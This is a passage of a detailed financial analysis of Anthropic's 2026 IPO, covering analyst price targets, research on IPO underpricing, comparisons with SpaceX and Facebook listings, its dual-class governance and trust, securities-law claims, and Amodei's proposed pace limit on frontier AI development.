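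Higher targets soon followed:

| Firm | Published | Target | Against the $81.91 close | Against about $126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needham | 19 November | $150 | +83% | +19% |
| Wedbush | 23 November | $120 | +47% | −5% |
| Canaccord Genuity | 24 November | $135 | +65% | +7% |
| Oppenheimer | by 24 November | $150 | +83% | +19% |

Oppenheimer's figure is an inference. Dina reports targets of up to $150 from Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush, and the other two were lower.

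Needham bases its case on the size of the market. According to 中财网's *华尔街力挺AI黑马Anthropic 目标价150美元* (2026), it thinks that AI could take in 10% of the $56 trillion the world spends on labour each year, and that Anthropic's scale and premium brand will keep it ahead. That share would be $5.6 trillion a year, so the $485 billion of revenue in the calculation above would be less than a tenth of the market. Anyone who accepts Needham's estimate of the market will find $83 cheap. Needham's analyst Scott Berg told Chittum that a price below the offer would turn out to be "a steal".

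Canaccord's David Hynes makes a similar argument in 新浪财经's *Canaccord首次覆盖Anthropic给予“买入”评级* (2026). He argues that as AI moves from helping employees to doing their work, companies can pay for it from their wage budgets as well as their software budgets. He sees early proof in Claude Code, a programming agent, because people who hand over whole tasks use far more computing than people who ask questions. He says the main risks are Anthropic's infrastructure commitments and whether it can keep its lead, which are also the sceptics' main concerns.

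Wedbush also stressed how early companies are in adopting AI, and called the stock the clearest way for public investors to own a leading developer. EconoTimes' *Wedbush Initiates Anthropic Coverage With Outperform Rating, Sets $120 Target* (2026) said the $120 target was 37% above the latest close of $87.64, but that was the close on 23 November, a week before the article appeared. By then the stock had closed at $106.45, and the target was only 13% higher.

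Baird's Rob Oliver joined the optimists in the week of 30 November. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported that he thought investors had become too pessimistic about AI, and that he set a target 13% above the share price at the time. That would put his target between $120 and $125, a level the stock passed within days.

The recommendations had little effect on the share price at first. Wedbush published on a day when Anthropic's shares fell while technology stocks rallied sharply, and Canaccord published its report about three and a half hours before the market opened on 24 November.

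### The investors who stayed away

Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management told Reuters on 24 November that the stock had probably come to market overpriced "like most IPOs", Dina reports. The following week's trading supports that view of the first trades, at $111.50. The case that the $83 offer price was too high is weaker, because the stock did about as well as the market from that price and underwriters usually price IPOs at a discount.

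Ken Mahoney of Mahoney Asset Management advised against buying the shares because too much about the company was unknown. He told Chittum that the cost of the computing build-out worried him most. He cited a *Financial Times* column which estimated that Anthropic would need more than $600 billion in annual revenue to earn an adequate return on its commitments. That is well below the $1 trillion that Damodaran expects in 2036.

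### When the underwriters' analysts may publish

On 24 November investors had no published ratings from the 22 banks that underwrote the IPO, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. US securities-industry rules bar any firm that takes part in an IPO from publishing research on the stock for ten days afterwards. The rules exempt smaller "emerging growth" companies, but Anthropic did not tick that box on its registration form.

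Needham, Wedbush, Canaccord and Oppenheimer all published research during the ten days when underwriters may not, so none of them can have been an underwriter unless it broke the rule. They earned nothing from the offering, though such brokers make money when clients trade and may hope for work from Anthropic later. Goldman was being paid to sell the shares, and its revenue forecast reached the press without a rating or price target.

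The ban, counted from 18 November, ended on Saturday 28 November. Most underwriters customarily wait 25 days, until Sunday 13 December, so their first reports are likely on Monday 14 December, one day before the next lock-up release. Underwriters usually start with favourable ratings, so a neutral rating from Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley would be more informative than another buy.

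## How often new shares fall below their offer price, and what followed

Since 2001, about one American IPO in four has closed below its offer price on the first day, which makes Anthropic's two closes below $83 look less unusual. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, keeps the standard statistics. The latest edition of his *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) covers 9,343 IPOs and excludes very low-priced shares, banks, blank-cheque companies and many foreign listings.

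### First-day gains and losses

| Period | Average first-day gain | Closed below the offer price | Closed exactly at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–2025 | 19.0% | 16.5% | 13.0% |
| 1999–2000 | 64.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |
| 2001–2025 | 19.1% | 23.9% | 5.5% |
| 2025 alone | 29.3% | 24.4% | 2.2% |

Anthropic's first-day gain of 17.1% was close to the average for new stocks but well above the median, which has been only 7.0% since 1980. A few enormous gains pull the average up. Anthropic's gain was also a little above the 13.3% average since 2001 for companies with yearly sales of at least $500 million. Smaller companies averaged about 20% or more over the same period.

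Technology companies have gained 31.2% on average since 1980, or 19.8% excluding the internet bubble years of 1999 and 2000, according to Ritter's tables on technology stocks, *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026).

Most IPOs in these numbers close their first day above the offer price, which is hard to reconcile with Peter Andersen's remark, in Dina's report, that most come to market overpriced.

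Ritter also calculates the "money left on the table", which is the first-day gain per share times the number of shares offered, excluding any over-allotment option. For Anthropic it comes to $13.9 billion, compared with a total of $13.1 billion for all 90 IPOs he counts in 2025. Using the closing price on 24 November, the same calculation gives a loss of about $1.1 billion for the investors who had received those shares.

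Ritter's underpricing tables stop at the first close, so they don't show how many stocks fall below the offer price later. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose a stock closes its first day 17% above the offer price and then moves at random, with no tendency to gain or lose. The chance of at least one close below the offer price depends on how much it moves in a day:

| Typical daily move | Within 3 more sessions | Within 21 sessions | Within a year |
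|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.5% | 29% | 81% |
| 6% | 8% | 53% | 91% |

A daily move of 3.5% would be fairly normal for a young technology company, and options traders expected 6% from Anthropic on 24 November. Real stocks have more extreme days than this model allows, and they tend to rise a little over a year, so the figures are only approximate. Even so, most stocks with Anthropic's start will probably close below their offer price at some point in their first year. Closing below it on the fourth day was unusual, even in such a volatile week.

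### Why companies sell their shares too cheaply

An average first-day gain of 19% means companies regularly sell shares for much less than investors will pay a few hours later. Economists have several explanations, and more than one may be right.

Kevin Rock (1986), in *Why New Issues Are Underpriced*, starts from the fact that some investors know more than others. Suppose two companies sell shares at $10, and one stock will trade at $12 and the other at $8. An ordinary investor can't tell them apart and orders 100 shares of each. Well-informed investors order only the good one, so it is oversubscribed, and she gets 25 shares of it and all 100 of the bad one. She makes $50 on the first and loses $200 on the second, even though the two offerings were fairly priced on average. This is a form of winner's curse, in which ordinary investors get their full orders mainly when well-informed investors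 don't want the shares.

Offer prices have to be lower for ordinary investors to keep buying. In this example, she breaks even at an offer price of $8.80, even though the stocks return +36% and −9% on their first day, an average of about 14%.

Rock's theory predicts that an investor who orders every new issue, and receives only the shares available, will earn little of the average gain. Koh and Walter (1989) tested this in Singapore, where brokers allotted oversubscribed shares by lottery and published the odds. Across 66 offerings, the average first-day return was 27% before adjusting for the chance of getting shares and about 1% after.

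The theory probably explains less about Anthropic's IPO, because the company's banks chose who got shares and large investors had all heard of the company. But individuals should still be wary when a broker fills their IPO order completely, because it may mean that demand from other investors was weak.

Benveniste and Spindt (1989) explain low offer prices as a way for banks to learn what investors would pay. An investor who would pay $100 for a share has a reason to tell the bank $80, because admitting the truth raises the price she has to pay. The bank can get an honest answer only by rewarding it, so it gives larger allotments to investors who reveal strong demand and sets the price below what that demand would support, which makes the allotments worth having.

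The evidence on how banks allot shares is mixed. Cornelli and Goldreich (2001) examined one European bank's order books for 39 share sales and found that it favoured investors whose orders named a price, which gave the bank more information. Jenkinson and Jones (2004) looked at 27 IPOs run by another European bank and found little sign of this. That bank mostly favoured investors it expected to hold the shares.

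Another, less flattering explanation is that banks gain from pleasing the clients who receive the shares. Their fee can give them little incentive to charge more. Anthropic's underwriters earned roughly half a billion dollars on $81.3 billion of stock, or about 0.6%. If the fee rises in proportion to the price, charging clients $1 more per share would have brought the sellers $980 million and the 22 banks about $6 million in total. A bank therefore does better with a lower price if its clients return even 1% of their gains as trading commissions.

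Some banks have collected much more than 1%. In 2002 Credit Suisse First Boston paid $100 million to settle charges that it had given shares in popular IPOs to clients who passed back between a third and two-thirds of their profits through inflated commissions. Nobody has accused Anthropic's underwriters of anything similar.

Muscarella and Vetsuypens (1989) found that 38 investment banks that sold their own shares to the public underpriced them about as much as other companies' shares. This is evidence against the idea that banks simply exploit inexperienced companies, since an investment bank can hardly be fooled about its own offering. It might still want to keep its clients happy, though, so the result doesn't rule out the commission explanation.

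### Offerings priced above their range

If banks have to reward investors for revealing demand, the reward should be largest when the news is good. Kathleen Hanley (1993) tested this on 1,430 American IPOs from 1983 to 1987. She found that when demand is strong, banks raise the offer price but not by enough, and the stock then rises further on its first day. She called this partial adjustment. Ritter's figures show that the pattern has lasted:

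| Offer price compared with the original range | Share of IPOs, 2020–2025 | Average first-day gain, 2020–2025 | Average first-day gain, 1980–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| Within | 55% | 21% | 12% |
| Above | 29% | 51% | 50% |

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its published range of $70 to $78, which puts it in the last row. Its 17.1% gain was a third of the recent average for that group and looks more like the gain of an offering priced within its range.

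Part of the difference arises because a few stocks with very large gains can lift the average well above what most above-range offerings achieve. In 2020 alone, 13 technology stocks doubled on their first day. Companies with large sales also tend to have smaller first-day gains. The market also mattered. Loughran and Ritter (2002) found that first-day gains are higher when share prices have been rising in the three weeks before an offering. When Anthropic set its price, the S&P 500 was about 7% below its October record, and it fell another 2.0% on the stock's first day.

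This finding is hard to reconcile with the theory that banks set low offer prices to reward investors for revealing information. Anyone can look up how the market has moved, so banks shouldn't need to reward investors for telling them. Yet banks seem to adjust the offer price for only part of the market's movement.

The banks set Anthropic's offer price at $83, $9 above the $74 middle of the range. The first close was $97.17, or $23.17 above the middle, so the banks' increase covered 39% of the difference. That fits Hanley's pattern, in which the offer price rises by only part of the difference. The close on 24 November was only $7.91 above the middle, less than the banks' increase. Measured to $126, the increase covered 17% of the difference.

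Whether the banks raised the price too little or too much therefore depends on which day's market price is used to judge it. Hanley's result concerns the first day, and by that day's price, $83 was too low. The result doesn't imply that the gain will last, but investors who sold in the first session received their reward regardless of the following Tuesday's price.

### SpaceX

The closest comparison is SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, which listed five months before Anthropic. It sold shares at $135 and initially raised about $75 billion, according to *SpaceX stock lifts off, rising above its IPO price* (Ruwitch, 2026). The over-allotment option brought the total to $85.7 billion, the figure BNN Bloomberg gives.

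SpaceX's stock opened at $150 on 12 June and closed at $160.95, 19.2% above its offer price, according to the Investing.com price table *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*. Up to that point it had behaved much like Anthropic's. But it gained another 19.6% on its second day and reached $225.64 on its third, 67% above the offer price. Three sessions later it was down to $154.60, after a one-day fall of 16.4%.

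SpaceX first fell below its $135 offer price on 15 July, its 22nd day of trading, when it slid to $134. The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) linked the decline to worries about debt-funded AI spending and higher interest rates, and to early investors taking profits. Much of that explanation could also apply to Anthropic's fall in November. In July, SpaceX had just borrowed $25 billion in the bond market, and its shares had dropped about 13% since joining the Nasdaq-100, despite forced buying by index funds.

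SpaceX fell further, ending July at about $108, according to the monthly prices in Digrin's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)*. Morningstar's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Class A SPCX* gives a low of $104.91, 22% below the offer price. Analysts had warned that the first lock-up release, due after the company's results in early August, could push the stock down further. Instead, it rose by a third that month to about $144, which is mildly reassuring for Anthropic's holders ahead of 15 December.

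SpaceX's shares have since crossed their offer price several times. They fell from $145.23 in late October to $127.44 on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). The percentage changes in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) imply a close of about $132 on Friday 4 December, 2% below the offer price. Anthropic's shares closed 52% above their offer price that day.

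SpaceX's first recovery did not last, and after six months its shareholders are roughly where they started. SpaceX and Anthropic share many risks and investors, so SpaceX is a good comparison but far from an independent one.

### Facebook and other large listings

Reporters cite Facebook most often. It listed on 18 May 2012 at $38, after raising its original range of $28 to $35 and enlarging the offering by a quarter in the final week. Underwriters bought heavily to support the stock on the first day, and it closed 23 cents up. It closed at $34.03 on the second day, and by early September it had fallen to less than half its offer price. Phillips notes that it did not close above $38 again until 2 August 2013, more than 14 months after listing. Three years after the IPO, it traded at more than double its offer price.

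Other famous listings went differently:

| Company, first trading day | Offer price | First-day change | First fell below the offer price | Three years after listing, against the offer price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 18 May 2012 | $38 | +0.6% | second day | about +110% |
| Alibaba, 19 September 2014 | $68 | +38% | after 11 months | about +160% |
| Uber, 10 May 2019 | $45 | −7.6% | first day | about −50% |
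| Saudi Aramco, 11 December 2019 | 32 riyals | +10% | after 3 months | about +10% |
| Rivian, 10 November 2021 | $78 | +29% | after 2 months | about −87% |
| SpaceX, 12 June 2026 | $135 | +19% | after a month | – |
| Anthropic, 19 November 2026 | $83 | +17% | fourth day | – |

The three-year changes are rounded and leave out dividends, which were substantial at Aramco. The Aramco figure allows for bonus shares.

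Uber closed its second day of trading at $37.10, 18% below its $45 offer price. The shares rose back above $45 within two months but fell below $15 in March 2020, as the pandemic kept people at home.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, first closed below its $68 offer price on 24 August 2015, during a worldwide sell-off that began in China. It traded above $300 in 2020, then fell below $68 again in 2022.

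Shares in Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, fell below their offer price of 32 riyals on 8 March 2020, after Saudi Arabia and Russia failed to agree on oil production and oil prices began to collapse. The fall had a clear cause outside the company, and the shares returned to 32 riyals within months as oil prices recovered.

Few articles about Anthropic mention Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, though its IPO was priced in a very similar way. Its banks set the offer price $4 above a range they had already raised, and the stock closed 29% higher on its first day. It fell below its $78 offer price in January 2022 and kept falling. Unlike Anthropic, Rivian had almost no revenue when it listed. But people often cite Facebook's 2012 IPO, even though Facebook was also very different from Anthropic because it was already solidly profitable.

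Facebook is cited so often partly because its shares are known to have recovered. In September 2012, an investor could not have distinguished it from the companies that never did. Cases chosen after their outcomes are known can support almost any conclusion, and the five older companies in the table were chosen that way. Even a fair sample of five would be too small to show much. If three-year returns on single stocks vary by 100 percentage points around their average, a modest assumption for new companies, the average of five is uncertain by about 45 points in either direction.

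### Does an early fall predict later returns?

Studies of larger samples find a weak relationship, and most of them measure the first day's return instead of later falls below the offer price. *The Persistence of IPO Mispricing and the Predictive Power of Flipping* (Krigman, Shaw and Womack, 1999) followed 1,232 of the larger American IPOs from 1988 to 1995. Stocks that did well on their first day tended to keep doing well over the following year, and those that started badly kept lagging. However, the stocks with the most extreme first-day gains did worst of all.

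They found a stronger signal in selling by large investors. When these investors quickly sold, or "flipped", the shares they had just received, the stock tended to do poorly afterwards. Stocks with little flipping beat the market by about 1.5 percentage points a month over the next six months. The data that could show how much Anthropic stock was flipped in its first week of trading are mostly private.

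In earlier work on 1,526 IPOs from 1975 to 1984, Ritter (1991) found instead that stocks with high first-day returns tended to do somewhat worse than others over three years. Both results can be true if enthusiasm lifts a stock for some months and then fades. Neither helps much with Anthropic, because its first-day gain of 17% would place it among the moderately successful IPOs in both studies. They have no separate category for a stock that starts well and falls below its offer price on the fourth day.

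An early fall could also matter simply because it lets people buy at a lower price. Ritter's three-year returns show how much the starting price is worth. The table covers technology IPOs from 1980 to 2023, without 1999 and 2000, and the comparison with the market is in percentage points:

| Technology companies | From the offer price | Against the market | From the first close | Against the market |
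|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (2,689) | +73.3% | +25.8 | +42.3% | −5.1 |
| Sales above $100 million (963) | +82.5% | +43.1 | +53.1% | +13.7 |
| Sales above $100 million, unprofitable (417) | +71.8% | +41.7 | +41.2% | +11.1 |

The difference between the two starting points is the first-day gain, which most investors never get. Somebody who bought Anthropic at $81.91 on 24 November paid slightly less than the offer price, but would be too optimistic to expect the returns in the left-hand columns. Those are averages for all IPOs, and most of those companies did not lose their whole first-day gain in three sessions.

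The results also depend heavily on whether the internet bubble is included. In Ritter's figures, shares in 1,042 venture-backed technology companies that listed between 1999 and 2024 lost an average of 13.0% over three years from the first close, 19.6 points worse than the market. More than 400 of those companies listed in 1999 and 2000. These figures are the better starting point for an investor who thinks the AI boom resembles that period, and the choice of figures matters far more than whether the stock closed at $81.91 or $83.01 in its first week.

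Anthropic's valuation gives some support to the comparison. Ritter divides each company's market value, using the basic share count, by its sales over the previous 12 months. The median ratio for newly listed technology companies was 26.5 in 1999 and 31.7 in 2000, and it has not been above 15.2 in any year since. At $83 a share, Anthropic's ratio was about 29.

High valuations of this kind have been a better warning of poor long-term returns than early price moves. *Are IPOs Really Underpriced?* (Purnanandam and Swaminathan, 2004) compared more than 2,000 IPOs from 1980 to 1997 with similar listed companies. The IPOs that looked most expensive at the offer price rose more on their first day but returned less over the following years.

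But the median company that went public in 1999 had yearly sales of $12 million. Anthropic had roughly 3,000 times as much, most of it earned in the last six months. If yearly sales are estimated as four times third-quarter revenue, its price-to-sales ratio at $83 falls to about 16, close to the medians for 2020 and 2021.

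## What the fall changed for Anthropic and for others

Anthropic had collected the money from its IPO before the stock fell below $83, so the fall cost it nothing directly. Facebook's stock spent more than a year below its offer price without the company running out of cash, and Anthropic could probably have done the same. A long fall would still have hurt Anthropic, mostly by lowering the value of shares it has yet to sell or has promised to its staff.

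### What a long fall would cost

A company that raises money by selling stock gives away more of itself when the price is low. Suppose Anthropic wanted another $50 billion. On the fully diluted count of 18.14 billion shares, it would have to issue:

| Share price | New shares for $50 billion | Addition to the share count |
|---|---|---|
| $126.00 | 397 million | 2.2% |
| $83.00 | 602 million | 3.3% |
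| $81.91 | 610 million | 3.4% |
| $60.00 | 833 million | 4.6% |

If Anthropic sold new shares at $81.91 instead of $83, it would have to issue 8 million more to raise the same amount, a negligible dilution for existing shareholders. At $60 the dilution would be meaningful, but only if Anthropic needed to raise more money, and the IPO proceeds alone cover the roughly $70 billion of commitments due by September 2027.

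Employees would notice the fall sooner. Companies usually fix the number of shares in a stock award when they grant it, so an employee promised $1 million of stock at $83 gets 12,048 shares. Those shares are worth about $987,000 at $81.91 and $723,000 at $60. At $60, Anthropic would have to grant more stock, which dilutes everyone else, or risk losing the employee to a rival. Employees with older awards were somewhat protected, since private investors had probably paid around $57 a share in May.

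The seven partners that bought Class N stock at $83 were together down about $340 million on 24 November and up about $13.5 billion by 4 December. Older stakes matter much more. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, so a $1 change in the share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion and Google's by about $1.8 billion. If they carry those stakes at market value, Anthropic's share price will affect their reported profits, but only the price on 31 December, when both companies end their quarter, will count.

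Charities have a stake as well. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth $70.3 billion at the offer price, about $0.9 billion less on 24 November, and $107 billion at $126 a share.

### Why a low price does not invite a takeover

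For many companies the worst danger of a low share price is a hostile takeover. A bidder buys enough stock to outvote the management, replaces the directors and has the new board approve a sale. At Anthropic this plan fails at the first step, whatever the stock costs, because of the way Anthropic divides votes in its prospectus:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders, staff | 49.9% of general votes, between them | Yes |
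| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

A bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and would still be outvoted by a single share held by the founders. Buying Amazon's or Google's stake wouldn't help, because their Class N stock converts to Class A when an outsider buys it, and Class A's vote is capped at 49.9% however many shares there are. Lichtenberg adds that issuing new stock can't dilute the founders' share of the vote either.

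Even with the founders on its side, the bidder would control only three of the seven board seats. The trust fills the other four. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. They include the chair, Neil Shah, a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

The trust does not fully control its majority on the board. It picks three directors outright, but a fourth needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). If the committee objects, it can put the choice to a vote of Anthropic's employees, 吕 reports. The founders and the trust can therefore each obstruct the other.

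Public shareholders decide something only if most of the co-founders can't agree how to vote. The founders' votes are then split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The founders' share of the vote disappears if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. A bidder with most of the Class A stock could then win three board seats, still a minority, and under Delaware law a merger needs the board's approval.

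*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reviews the charter in force before the IPO and finds no way for shareholders to override the trust. Any power to override or abolish it is presumably in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

Weak voting rights don't seem to have hurt investors at other companies. Lichtenberg cites Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. This is probably because founders of the most sought-after companies are in the best position to insist on keeping control, not because weak votes are good for shareholders.

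### The public-benefit duty, and how investors can press the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Being a public benefit corporation matters most when someone offers a lot of money for the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Twitter in 2022. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner, they could hardly have refused an offer so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation may consider other things besides the price. At Anthropic, though, the voting structure already provides most of this protection against an unwanted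 takeover.

Shareholders would struggle to enforce the duty in court. Delaware law lets them sue over the balance only if they hold at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. For Anthropic, $2 million bought about 24,400 shares on 24 November and 15,900 on 4 December. Judges then accept the directors' decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and decided as a sensible person could. 吕 notes that this protects the board from angry investors when it puts safety ahead of profit. It also makes the promise to the public hard to enforce, since only shareholders can bring such a case.

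Shareholders can still sell their shares or complain in public, and some have better ways to influence Anthropic than through their shares. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that set out when it can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment, although there is no evidence that any supplier has used these terms to influence the company.

Anthropic's employees may have the most influence. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and took him back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Neither group had a vote. Many of the employees were waiting to sell stock in a deal that Altman's removal had put in doubt. Anthropic's employees also own stock, and they may get a vote on the fourth trust seat. If a low share price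 ever changes who runs Anthropic, the change will more likely come through them than through a bidder.

### Suing over a loss

Investors who lose money in an IPO sometimes sue under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933. To win, they have to show that the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated or left out a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would have thought important. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Once they have proved this, the company has very few defences, but directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

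Damages start from the price the investor paid, but the law counts no more than the offer price. From that it subtracts the price at which the investor sold or, if the investor still holds the stock, its value on the day of the suit. For Anthropic this gives:

| Investor | Gain or loss per share | Most that Section 11 allows |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $83.00, holds, suit filed at the 24 November close | −$1.09 | $1.09 |
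| Paid $111.50, holds, suit filed at the 24 November close | −$29.59 | $1.09 |
| Paid $83.00, sold at that day's low of $75.61 | −$7.39 | $7.39 |
| Paid $83.00, holds, suit filed at the 4 December close | about +$43 | nothing |

So the investors with the heaviest losses could have claimed almost nothing. If all 1.127 billion IPO shares had qualified on 24 November, claimable losses would have totalled about $1.2 billion. Defendants can reduce that further by proving that something other than the misstatement caused the fall, and the sell-off in AI stocks would have given them ample evidence.

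Nearly everyone who held their shares lost their claim when the price recovered. Those who sold below $83 still have claims, of up to $9.15 a share at the lowest reported trade. The law fixes a holder's loss on the day of filing, so if a suit had been filed on 24 November, someone who kept the stock until judgment could in theory still claim $1.09 a share despite a gain of $43. A court might well refuse. In *Beecher v. Able* (1975), a New York judge decided that panic selling had pushed a security below its real value on the day of the suit, and used a higher value to calculate the loss.

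Investors who bought on the exchange face another obstacle. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that they must trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging. Insiders could sell from the first day of trading, so someone who bought that afternoon can't easily prove that the shares came from the IPO rather than from an employee, while an investor who received an allotment at $83 can.

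No Section 11 suit against Anthropic appears to have been reported by 6 December. Facebook's investors sued within a week of its listing in 2012, and the company settled for $35 million in 2018. Anthropic's investors still have time, since the law gives them a year from discovering a misstatement and up to three years from the offering, but they would first have to find a misstatement. The registration statement has more than 90 pages on risks, including risks to humanity's existence and the difficulty of replacing the directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, so it would be hard to argue that Anthropic hid them.

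### Other AI companies

Before the listing, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week* called the IPO a key test for the AI boom. On 24 November, TechCrunch described the result as worrying. According to Inquisitr's summary of the argument, if the slump continued for weeks, it could lower the valuations of private AI companies and hurt their chances of going public.

Anthropic's share price can affect what private developers are worth, because investors often value a private company by applying a listed company's ratio of market value to sales. Anthropic's ratio was about 29 at $83, using the basic share count. A private developer with $10 billion of yearly sales would be worth $290 billion on that ratio, $286 billion at Anthropic's 24 November close, and $440 billion at $126. Investors would not apply the ratio this mechanically, but the two closes below $83 gave them very little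 reason to offer less. The larger drop from the first day's $97.17 gave them more reason to do so.

TechCrunch's warning depended on a long slump, so it was never tested, because the stock was back above $83 on the third day. By December, comparison with Anthropic was, if anything, helping other AI companies. According to AiSeek, the CNBC host Jim Cramer was calling Anthropic a more important guide to the market than Nvidia, and saw its recovery as a rebuttal to doubts that AI developers can create lasting value.

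SpaceX is a somewhat better test. Its stock was well below its offer price in late July, and Anthropic still had a record IPO in November. SpaceX's recovery in between must have helped, but its slump was much longer than Anthropic's and clearly did not close the IPO market permanently.

Reporters had described OpenAI and Anthropic as racing each other to the stock market, and OpenAI was still private in early December. It is difficult to tell from outside whether Anthropic's bad week affected OpenAI's plans, since a company can prepare an IPO confidentially and slow down without announcing it. Private valuations also change mainly when a company raises money, so a two-day dip usually won't show up in them. The size of Anthropic's offering may matter more to OpenAI than the dip did, because many of the same funds would have to buy both stocks.

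### The training delay and the proposed speed limit

On Monday 30 November, with the stock already back above $83, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law for the most advanced AI models. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The law would also govern the overall pace of development and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models helps build a better one. Under that limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using its newest model to develop a successor.

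Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

Anthropic also acted on its own. It adopted a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. It moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and AiSeek reports that Anthropic may extend it if its safety work goes too slowly.

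For shareholders, the law differs from the delay because it would slow every American developer, so Anthropic might keep its lead. A delay that only Anthropic observes gives its rivals six weeks. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. That doesn't commit them to wait. Karpf objects that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race, and that the industry shouldn't set its own speed limit.

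### Do public shareholders punish caution?

Many people expected the stock market to make Anthropic less careful. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Sharma (2026) asks in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

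The fall below $83 is not evidence that they were right, because it came a week before Anthropic announced the delay. Investors also knew Amodei's general views when they bought. He had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that the industry must slow down, and investors who objected to a chief executive holding that view could have skipped the IPO.

Anthropic's stock rose when its training delay became public. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) was online shortly after 9 a.m. in New York, before the market opened. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the shares were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85. They closed up 15.9%.

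The share price that day doesn't establish that investors like caution. Index funds were buying and rumours about encryption were circulating, and either could have hidden a negative reaction to the delay. The law and the delay also appeared in the same essay, so we can't tell from the price how investors reacted to each. Some investors may even have taken the essay as good news about the technology, reasoning that a company that needs to slow down must have very capable models.

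The delay's expected effect was also small. If it pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, their present value would fall by 1.1% at a discount rate of 10% a year, or about $1 a share at the previous close of $91.88. Under a harsher assumption, revenue grows by 37% a year until a fixed date in 2031 and Anthropic never makes up the lost weeks. Revenue in 2031 would then be 3.6% lower, which would take about $3.30 off the share price.

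Options traders had recently expected the stock to move about 6% on an ordinary day. With that much noise, it would take around 11 similar announcements to detect an average effect of 3.6% and about 120 to detect one of 1.1%, and Anthropic has made only one. These estimates leave out what shareholders have most reason to fear, that customers will switch to a rival's newer model and stay there. That would show up in revenue over several quarters.

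Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, the month of its IPO, so a plaintiff might ask whether it had already decided to delay it when it sold the shares. If it had, the plaintiff would still have to argue that failing to disclose the decision was a material omission and connect it to a loss, which would be difficult because the stock rose on news of the delay.

A fairer test of Sharma's question would be a quarter in which revenue disappoints while a finished model waits for safety work. It isn't clear who at Anthropic would then decide whether to release it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly leaves such decisions to the board. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release. Anthropic's founders and trustees could outvote or ignore any outside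 shareholder who wanted the model released, but they would find it harder to ignore several thousand employees whose stock was losing value.
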